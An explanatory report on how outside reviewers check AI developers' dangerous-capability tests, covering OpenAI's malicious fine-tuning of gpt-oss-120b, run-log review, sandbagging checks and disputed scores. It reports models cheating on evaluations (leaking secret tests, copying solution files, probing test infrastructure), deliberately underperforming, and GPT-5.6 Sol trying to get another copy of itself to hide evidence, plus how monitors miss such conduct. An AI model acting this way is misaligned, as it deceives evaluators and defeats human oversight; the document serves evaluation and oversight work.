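Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests and to do better at biology and hacking, a process it called malicious fine-tuning. It then tested whether the fine-tuned model reached the High level of its Preparedness Framework, concluded that it did not, and released the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

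METR reviewed the method without re-running it. OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data, and run logs from an earlier experiment on a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the elicitation or the tests, and would take no more than 14 working days to carry out. METR's remit did not include whether to release the weights.

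METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA test for robustness | Fixed faults in the test and re-ran all the models |
| Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published this for one test |
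| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker has | Defined the attacker in its paper |
| Measure refusals before and after fine-tuning | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Explain what result would count as High | Partly answered |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones. OpenAI probably also counted the one that METR classed as partly addressed.

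#### Why ProtocolQA was decisive

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier model close to High, had not beaten the experts. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b had beaten them, OpenAI would have lost its only remaining comparison with experts that suggested the model was below High.

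The checks showed that the earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so correcting it strengthened OpenAI's case. But METR had also asked for training data more like the test, which could only make the low score harder to maintain. Both changes were necessary because the faulty test might have led OpenAI to overestimate the danger, while unrelated training data might have led it to underestimate it.

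METR asked OpenAI what results would make a model High, but did not get a clear answer. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR had originally compared the published paper with the draft on this issue, but removed the comparison at OpenAI's request because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

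OpenAI has since disclosed more about individual tests. The GPT-5.6 card gives a threshold for each of the four tests it uses for the High level in biology. On ProtocolQA, which now has open-ended answers, the threshold is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Sol scored 43.5%. The three GPT-5.6 models passed the other three thresholds, and OpenAI treated them as High as a precaution. o3 had also passed three of four tests, but OpenAI did not treat it as High. Both decisions may have been reasonable, because the two sets of tests were not identical and OpenAI had other evidence. But outsiders still can't tell how many tests a model must pass to be treated as High, so they can't say which single result would change the conclusion.

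METR's review improved the experiment while OpenAI could still change it, which a re-run after release could not have done. But METR relied on OpenAI's published account to judge most of the changes, and did not itself check that the final training had worked. Because the weights are public, another team could repeat the exercise with its own training data, without OpenAI's permission.

### Judging a fine-tuned variant

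A developer may report that even a fine-tuned variant failed a test. How much reassurance this gives depends on the quality of the training.

The training data should exercise the same skill as the test without including the test questions. General biology papers may do little to improve a model's ability to spot errors in protocols, so METR asked for data closer to ProtocolQA. If the data are too close to the test, the model may memorise answers, and a high score will exaggerate its ability. The reviewer should compare some training examples with some test questions and check that no protocol appears in both.

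**Amount of training.** The reviewer should ask for scores from several points during training. Suppose a model scores 30% after 1,000 examples, 36% after 2,000 and 42% after 4,000. Each doubling adds six points, and at that rate the model would pass a threshold of 50% at about 10,000 examples. The developer therefore stopped training too early to claim that 42% is the worst case. If the score had been 42% at both 2,000 and 4,000 examples, more of the same data would probably not help, though better data might.

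Training on a narrow task can make a model worse at other things, such as using tools or following long instructions, and the damaged model may then fail a dangerous task that the original could have done. The reviewer should therefore run a few general tests before and after the training. It also helps to compare scores on the dangerous test for the released model, a version trained only to stop refusing, and a version also trained on the task. OpenAI's separate results for the second version make this comparison possible. In an invented example, the three versions score 20%, 38% and 45%, so refusals account for 18 points and the task training for 7. If the last version had scored 33%, the task training would have made the model worse at the test, and the developer should use the 38% score.

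A fine-tuning test simulates an attacker with a certain amount of money, skill and data. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than the one defined in OpenAI's paper. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights, which an attacker could use without doing any training. OpenAI's threat model left this case out. A developer's staff are also far better at training models than most criminals, though a state might have laboratory data that the staff lack.

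### Should developers always fine-tune?

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post from around 2025 by a former OpenAI employee, argues that every leading developer will underestimate the risks unless it tests versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. Only OpenAI had committed to doing so at the time, and the post found limited evidence that it had followed through. One commenter, who had helped start work on dangerous capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that they would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. That goes too far, since prompts and tools alone have produced some of the largest known corrections to low scores. But fine-tuning can show how far a model is from an ability it doesn't yet have, which prompts and tools can't.

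The first obstacle to fine-tuning is the amount of work. For each kind of danger, someone has to collect data, run the training and check the result, often in the last weeks before a release. Time can be short: OpenAI, for example, set a limit of 14 working days for METR's recommendations. A developer could save effort by preparing the training data once and reusing it on each new model, and by fine-tuning only when a result is decisive and close to a threshold.

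Fine-tuning also creates a security risk, because a model trained to be good at attacks is more dangerous than the one the developer plans to release. That risk is a good reason to keep the fine-tuned version on a few well-guarded servers, give reviewers access only through an interface, and delete it afterwards. The case for not creating it at all is weaker, at least for an open-weight model, since outsiders will be able to make their own.

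The objection about realism is stronger, because most attackers can't fine-tune a model whose weights the developer keeps private. A fine-tuned model's score may therefore reflect a danger that will never arise. One commenter on the post pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds for it. Someone replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

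Whether to test a fine-tuned version should depend on who can change the weights. Every serious safety test of an open-weight model should include task-specific fine-tuning. For closed models, fine-tuning is worth doing when the developer lets customers fine-tune, when theft by a capable group is part of the threat model, or when a helpful-only version comes close to a threshold. In other cases, a helpful-only version with good tools is probably closer than a fine-tuned one to what an attacker could use.

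Developers do not seem to have made testing fine-tuned versions routine for closed models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it tried prompts and scaffolds, and mentions fine-tuning only as something that might bring out more capability. Its card for GPT-6 Astra contains a similar caveat. One company's cards can't establish how common the practice is, but OpenAI was the company that had promised to do it. A reviewer should ask whether the developer fine-tuned the model for any decisive test. If it didn't, a reviewer with fine-tuning access can train a variant on a few thousand examples and see whether the score changes.

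## Reading the run logs

A test score shows how often a model failed, but not why. Two models could each solve 30% of the tasks on a hacking test, where one tried sensible attacks but got the hard steps wrong, and the other failed half its attempts because the command line stopped responding. Only the first model's score is good evidence of what it can't do. Repeating the test won't distinguish the two cases, so the reviewer has to read the run logs to see how the attempts ended.

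The logs are also evidence of the developer's effort. If they are full of obvious faults, the developer probably never read them. Anyone who had read a few of the second model's failures, for example, would have noticed the broken command line and fixed it.

### How to sort the runs

The reviewer should draw a random sample of failures and another of successes before reading any of them. If the test has several attempts per task, each sample should cover as many tasks as possible, because ten failures on one task often share a cause. The reviewer should read successes too because almost any correction to a failed run raises the score. METR read only failed runs when it looked for broken tasks in its November 2025 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and called this "a highly biased procedure".

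Each run then gets one heading.

| Heading | What the log contains | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | A working setup, a real attempt and a wrong idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Spurious failure | A crashed tool, a missing file or a cut-off answer | Fix the fault and run the task again |
| Refusal | The model declines or gives an evasive answer | Run a helpful-only version |
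| Early stop | The model gives up or asks a question with budget to spare | Tell it to keep going and run the task again |
| Cheating | The model gets the answer by a route the task forbids | Close the route and run the task again |
| Holding back | Signs that the model could do better and chose not to | Leave the score alone and report the signs |
| Scoring error | A right answer marked wrong, or the reverse | Correct the mark |

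When a run fits two headings, the reader should file it under the event that first made an honest success impossible. AISI once gave a model a hacking challenge that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get at AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Under this rule, the reader records the run as a spurious failure, because the configuration mistake came first, and adds a note about the cheating.

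Some failures are harder to classify than others. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics problems. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no answer to one of them because it kept hitting its output limit, which is plainly a spurious failure. But when GPT-6 Astra had no web access, it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, which one reader might call an early stop and another might call a lack of ability.

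Two people should therefore sort the same runs separately, without knowing how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader finds 34 spurious failures among 100 and the other finds 30, with 26 in common. They agree on 88 of the 100 runs, but two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 56. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

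kappa = (0.88 − 0.564)/(1 − 0.564) = 0.72

By convention, a coefficient above about 0.6 is substantial agreement. The 12 disputed runs matter more, because with them unresolved the number of spurious failures could be anywhere from 26 to 38. A third reader can settle some of the disputed runs, and rerunning the task can settle others.

Large tests produce too many logs for people to read. METR had an AI monitor check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. A reviewer who relied on the monitor alone would have reported nearly twice the confirmed cheating rate. The monitor had caught 95% of the known cheating by other models, but this figure may overstate how much cheating it catches, since the known examples are the ones somebody managed to spot. The reviewer should therefore also read some runs that the monitor didn't flag.

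### An example with 100 failures

Suppose a model attempts 150 tasks once each and solves 50, scoring 33% against a threshold of 50%. Two readers review all 100 failures and attribute 30 to a file viewer that cut off long files and 70 to lack of ability. Whether the model would have reached the threshold with a working viewer depends on how many of those 30 tasks it would have solved.

| Treatment of the 30 spurious failures | Tasks solved | Score |
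|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 50 of 150 | 33% |
| Drop them from the test | 50 of 120 | 42% |
| Count half as successes | 65 of 150 | 43% |
| Count them all as successes | 80 of 150 | 53% |
| Fix the viewer and run them again; 12 succeed | 62 of 150 | 41% |

Before the rerun, the score could be anywhere from 33% to 53%, so the developer can't claim that the model is below the threshold. METR's elicitation guidelines allow a tester to count spurious failures as successes, which would put this model over the threshold. Dropping those tasks instead has the same flaw as refusal correction, since tasks with long files are probably harder than average. In the rerun, the model still scores below the threshold, but by 9 points instead of 17.

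The readers then check the 50 successes and find that in 4 of them the model copied its answer from a solution file that somebody had left on the machine. Without any reruns, the range widens to 31–53%. The reviewer should delete the file and run those 4 tasks again too.

If the test had produced 2,000 failures and the readers had found 30 spurious in a sample of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for the spurious share would run from 22% to 40%, or about 440 to 790 runs. If the threshold fell inside the resulting range of scores, they would need to read more of the logs.

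Corrections of this kind don't always change the conclusions. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's estimated ability rose by about 28%. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so neither the comparison between the two models nor METR's risk assessment changed.

### Cheating

Cheating can make a score too low as well as too high. Testers usually mark a run as a failure when they catch the model cheating, even though it might have been able to do the task honestly. As with a refusal, the failure doesn't show whether the model can do the task.

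Every model covered in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat on hacking challenges at least sometimes. The models searched the web for solutions, attacked machines outside the task and probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more than capability.

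*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how cheating affects scores by running 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts and auditing all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. A reviewer who gives a model web access and sees its score rise by 15 points may only have given it a way to look up the answers.

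Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. The strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some cheating moved from web searches to the test infrastructure. Blocking the web page or deleting the leaked file is more reliable than a warning.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

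In June 2026, METR couldn't get a usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. OpenAI had given METR good access, including the final checkpoint, a railfree version, Sol's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report. The railfree version made a large difference in SecureBio's DNA-screening test, but removing refusals doesn't stop a model from cheating.

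METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task in human working hours that it completes half the time. A model with a 10-hour horizon may itself finish such a task in minutes. METR has the model attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 2 hours and b = 1, the model would complete 8-hour tasks 20% of the time.

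METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
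| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

To locate the point where success falls to 50%, the curve must be fitted to a mix of successes and failures on long tasks. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting those runs as successes gave an estimate far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating and treats Sol as unable to do those tasks honestly, so it is less solid than it looks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so another tester could get a different rate from the same model.

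METR therefore did not treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

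The conclusion looks right in hindsight, because OpenAI declared only the High level for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the evidence for it was weak, since the benchmark scores came from the developer and a past trend can't show whether a new model breaks it. It would have been better to close the loopholes and repeat just the long tasks, if there had been time.

How cheating runs are scored matters much less when either method leads to the same decision. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the 14 cheating runs as successes instead of failures would have raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Both figures were far below the level that worried METR. As with refusals, the reviewer needs to rerun the tasks only if the threshold lies between the two scores.

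Sol also tried to conceal misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed these incidents. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

Newer OpenAI models cheat very rarely on one public test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. As of December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

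These rates are not comparable with METR's, because Gray Swan used different tasks and a broad definition of cheating. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate is encouraging, but the logs are still worth reading, because hacking challenges give agents other opportunities to cheat and a monitor can miss well-hidden cheating.

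### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also recognise a test of a dangerous ability and fail on purpose, to avoid the scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring. Researchers call this sandbagging. Repeating the test would not reveal it, because the same tasks would give the model the same clues that it was being tested, and it would hold back again. The reviewer's score would match the developer's, perhaps task by task. New prompts or tools might not help either if the task still looked like a test. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily have recognised METR's tasks.

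The model's written reasoning is the most direct place to look. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also gave models questions that they could answer only by using a clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to tell that the model had used it. So a complicated plan to deceive testers would probably leave traces in the written reasoning.

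But a model doesn't need a complicated plan to fail a test deliberately. On a multiple-choice question, it only has to pick a wrong option. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, as they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

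Small samples limit the evidence further. METR ran a monitor over 51 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning records, and it flagged seven, all false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If 5% of the model's reasoning records had contained an explicit plan to fail, a monitor with that detection rate would still have had about a 13% chance of detecting none in a sample of 51. METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, which an outsider can't confirm from the logs.

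Anthropic published a larger check in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous capability tests, covering two partly trained checkpoints, the final model and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness and anything else that looked odd. A researcher reviewed the grader's response whenever the grader gave any score for sandbagging, or at least 3 out of 10 for concern. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

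A thousand transcripts are enough to detect a general habit. If Opus 4.6 had openly planned to fail in 1% of runs and the grader had caught only half of those, the chance of finding none would be below 1%. The sample is weaker evidence about any single decisive test, because Anthropic had around 200 tasks or more, or about five transcripts per task. A grader from another developer would also have been safer than one closely related to Opus 4.6.

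Anthropic also looked for sandbagging that the model never put into words. A model that learned partway through training to hold back might do worse on a task than it had before. Anthropic therefore flagged any task where an earlier checkpoint's 30th-percentile result beat a later checkpoint's 70th-percentile result. It flagged eight of about 200 tasks.

- Three concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later checkpoints refused them, and the helpful-only version scored highly.
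- Two were AI research tasks on which every checkpoint did well and cheating was easy.
- One was a cyber task, where Anthropic blamed a quirk that disappeared when the model had more room for text.
- Two more weapons tasks had few refusals and no clear explanation. After what it called a cursory investigation, Anthropic put the drop down to harmless variation.

The last two tests deserved more than a cursory investigation, since a model would have most reason to hold back on them. The method would also miss a model that had held back from the earliest checkpoint, because it would show no drop. Anthropic itself wrote that subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

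A reviewer can also test the model on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the model is excellent at finding faults in ordinary laboratory procedures but does poorly on nearly identical dangerous ones without refusing them, the difference needs an explanation. Fine-tuning on the task can sometimes bring out an ability that a model doesn't otherwise show. Neither method can rule out sandbagging. A reviewer who finds no sign of it can report only that, along with the number of logs checked and the share of known examples the monitor catches.

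### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes what looks like a model's error is a mistake in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several of their physics problems wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Checks after the last runs also turned up two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the team accepted more than one answer.

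In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six published physics tests. On the three that drew on public exercises, the auditors reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and found only four real mistakes. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

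Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit because the auditors removed 86 questions. Sol had about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it. The auditors had checked only questions that Sol failed on every attempt, so any faulty questions it had passed at least once stayed in. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The auditors repaired 29 of the benchmark's 50 questions and removed only one, so this rise is much better evidence that the old score was too low.

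Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. They can also keep a model below a threshold. Suppose a test has 60 questions, 6 of which have wrong keys, and a threshold of 80%. A model that knows 85% of the answers would get about 46 marks, or 77%, if the questions with wrong keys are as hard as the rest.

To find errors in the answer key, the reviewer can start with questions where several strong models give the same answer but the key marks it wrong, and have a specialist solve them without seeing the key. The specialist should also solve, again without the key, a random sample of the questions that the model got right. Physicists can settle most disputes by calculation, but in biology the correct fix for a failed laboratory procedure may be a matter of judgement, and confirming it could take an experiment. If specialists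 still disagree, the reviewer should score the test with and without the disputed questions.

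## What a difference between two results means

A full review produces three scores for a test: the one the developer reported, the reviewer's reproduction under the developer's settings, and the reviewer's re-elicited score. The table shows what each combination usually means. "Higher", "equal" and "lower" compare the re-elicited score with the reproduction, because the reviewer ran both and knows what changed between them. Differences that chance could easily explain don't count, and "equal" means within a margin the reviewer set in advance.

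| Reproduction | Re-elicitation | Likeliest explanations | Next check | What the reviewer may say about the developer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Higher | The developer's setup held the model back, or the reviewer gave hints or missed cheating | Read the logs of the newly solved tasks, then undo the changes one at a time | Better methods existed, and the developer didn't use them |
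| Matches | Equal | The developer elicited the model well, or both setups share a weakness, such as refusals | Try the reviewer's methods on a model that someone has deliberately under-elicited | These methods found nothing that the developer had missed |
| Matches | Lower | The reviewer's methods suit the model badly, or a new tool is broken | Read the failed runs and repair the new setup | Nothing new |
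| Doesn't match | Higher | One side made an error under the developer's settings, and the elicitation was probably weak too | Explain the mismatch, then work out how much each cause contributed | The elicitation was probably weak, by an unknown amount |
| Doesn't match | Equal | The developer misreported the score, or one fault affects both of the reviewer's runs | Re-score the developer's saved answers and compare the settings | Nothing until the mismatch has an explanation |
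| Doesn't match | Lower | The reviewer has the wrong checkpoint or a broken setup | Confirm the checkpoint and reproduce another known score | Nothing |

When the reproduction doesn't match the reported score, the direction of the mismatch is a clue to its cause. Most faults in a setup, such as a crashed tool or a short output limit, lower the score. The main exceptions are lenient graders and leaked answers, which raise it. A reproduction well above the reported score therefore suggests a fault in the developer's run, and one well below it suggests a fault in the reviewer's. Without a reproduction, it can be impossible to tell what caused a difference. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's RE-Bench scores, for example, could have any of several causes.

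### Four separate claims

When a reviewer gets a higher score than the developer, readers often confuse four claims that need different evidence. In an invented example, a test has a threshold of 50% and the developer reports 30%. The reviewer first reproduces the 30%, then adds a debugger and a larger token budget and gets 45%, with a standard error of 2 points.

| Claim | What would establish it | In the example |
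|---|---|---|
| The developer's number was wrong | A different score from the same answers, or records of a run that differed from its description | No, because the reproduction gives 30% |
| The elicitation was weak | A genuine, higher score from methods the developer could reasonably have used | Yes, by 15 points |
| The developer was careless or dishonest | Records of what its staff knew and decided | Unknown |
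| The model crosses the threshold | A score of at least 50% from methods that a relevant attacker could use | Not shown, because the upper limit is about 48% |

The developer elicited the model badly, but its conclusion that the model is below the threshold still holds, with a margin of 5 points instead of 20. The upper limit of 48% allows only for chance under the reviewer's methods, and better methods might raise the score further. If the score went from 30% to 38% with the debugger and then to 45% with the larger budget, one more improvement of that size would take it past 50%. The reviewer should report that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, but that the test no longer supports a claim that it is far below. Under a "cannot rule out" rule like the one OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills, that would be reason enough for stronger safeguards.

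A reviewer's result can also cross a threshold when there was nothing wrong with the developer's elicitation. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the developer gets 49%, the reviewer gets 51%, and many more runs confirm both figures. The developer did nearly as well as the reviewer, and any two competent teams might differ by two points. But the model has still crossed the threshold, and the developer has to act on that.

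Carelessness is much harder to establish, because a score gap doesn't show what the developer's staff knew, and a careless developer can report an accurate score by luck. The reviewer can ask whether the better method was public at the time, whether the developer could have afforded it, and whether the developer's logs showed the fault. For example, Meta's later decision to test Llama 3 without tools is easier to criticise than its original test, because by then Meta knew about Project Naptime. Establishing dishonesty requires more evidence, such as notes showing that staff had a higher score and left it out.

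### When the reviewer scores lower

The best-known case of an outside score falling below a developer's is that of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard math problems from Epoch AI. Developers want high scores on this test. OpenAI reported a top score of about 25% when it announced o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

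OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, so the higher score it reported was not necessarily false. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, given the model more computing power while it worked, or tested it on a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI had used a newer release of FrontierMath than OpenAI had.

The two results may also come from different versions of the model. Hashnode Hub's *OpenAI’s o3 Model Underperforms in Independent Math Benchmark, Raising Transparency Concerns* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had early access to o3 and tested it on its own benchmark. The foundation wrote that every version OpenAI released was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI acknowledged that the version it demonstrated differed from the one it released.

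A smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, had produced an even wider gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32%, with a Python tool and high reasoning effort, with the 11% that Epoch AI got at the same effort with its own scaffold. OpenAI also reported over 28% on the hardest tier of problems, not far below its overall score, whereas Epoch AI found that the model, at medium effort, solved far more of the easiest tier than of the others. A different mix of problems could explain part of this, but Epoch AI wrote that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

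Epoch AI therefore couldn't re-run the test with the same settings, and the explanations remain untested guesses. With the right materials, it could easily have checked them by running the released o3 on the December problems to see how much the choice of problems mattered, and in OpenAI's scaffold with OpenAI's budget to see how much the setup mattered. Any remaining difference would probably have come from the model.

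Some readers suspected a less innocent cause for the gap between the two scores, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch AI was still preparing that set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. A model that had memorised answers should do noticeably worse on those 50 than on the rest. But memorised answers are a poor explanation for the gap, since they would probably have raised Epoch AI's score as well.

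Epoch AI now recommends its run logs for the public problems as the best way to understand its settings. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, but their logs are enough for a developer to compare the two setups.

A developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous capability test, so it would welcome an even lower score from an outside tester. Suppose FrontierMath measured a dangerous skill and had a threshold of 20%. OpenAI's 25% would put the December model over the threshold. Epoch AI's 10% would be no reason to reverse that finding, because Epoch AI used a different setup and probably tested a different model. To show that the released version was safer, someone would have to test it with OpenAI's best scaffold and budget.

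A lower outside score also doesn't confirm a developer's finding that its model is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the developer gets 30%, and an outside reviewer gets 20%. The reviewer's methods missed at least 10 points of ability that the developer had already found, so they would probably also have missed anything the developer overlooked.

When a reviewer uses poor methods, a lower score than the developer's is only weak evidence that the developer elicited the model well. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer's elicitation was good. With poor methods, the reviewer would score below 30% nine times in ten if it was good, and eight times in ten if it was weak. A score below 30% then raises the chance of good elicitation from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

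The reviewer should start again from the developer's scaffold and try to improve it. If there is no time for this, the higher score is still the better lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the successes behind it were genuine.

A reviewer's run can reveal a weakness in the developer's setup even if it solves fewer tasks overall. Suppose the developer's run solved 12 of 40 tasks and the reviewer's solved only 8, but 3 of those 8 were tasks that the developer's run had failed. Together, the two runs solved 15 tasks, or 37.5%. Some of the three may be lucky successes that the developer's setup would also have had on a second attempt, so the reviewer should run those tasks several more times under both setups. If the reviewer's setup continues to solve them more often, the developer's setup was missing something that those tasks need.

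### When the results agree

Agreement on a high score is more convincing than agreement on a low one. Two testers can both get a low score because their elicitation has the same weakness, which is more likely if the reviewer used the developer's scaffold. A second high score makes it less likely that the successes came from a fault in the test. Testers can also agree on one benchmark and still disagree about the model, as CAISI and DeepSeek did over V4 Pro.

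AISI's December 2026 results for OpenAI's Astra models agreed with OpenAI's system card of November 17, which rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

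Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. Constantin gives the median cost as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about 15 hours. Most criminals could afford that. AISI said the results supported the part of OpenAI's Critical rating about novel attacks on hardened targets.

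Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in the test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they in effect began from an assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

A head start weakens the evidence from a success because it removes part of the task. OpenAI's definition requires an end-to-end attack, but these runs are poor evidence that the models could have broken into the network from outside. Repeating the runs under the same conditions wouldn't help, because they only measure the success rate of an attack that starts with the extra access. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 runs already give that rate a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100%.

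The runs are still strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they meet OpenAI's whole definition. Even with the extra access, the models had to find their own way through a network that followed many standard defensive practices and had no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same access and failed every time, so the error alone didn't make the range easy. Real attackers also often begin with a foothold, for example after tricking an employee.

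The error has the opposite effect on Sol's result. It makes Sol's failure more informative, because a model that fails even with a head start is less likely to succeed without one. AISI still cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The range also differed from a real company's network. No security team was watching it, so the runs can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. It was smaller than most networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside it separately, which would settle most of the doubt about the setup error.

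OpenAI had already chosen the stricter rating, so the error has little effect on what OpenAI should do now. The error would have mattered much more if OpenAI had rated the models below Critical. AISI could then have said that its results cast serious doubt on the lower rating, but it would have needed runs from outside the network before saying that the models met the end-to-end definition.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, FrontierCyber, in which the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the Elite ones. The poor Elite result doesn't cancel a good one on Zero Energy, because FrontierCyber is about finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which relates mainly to OpenAI's other route to Critical. A model needs to meet only one of the two routes.

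### When a test can no longer inform

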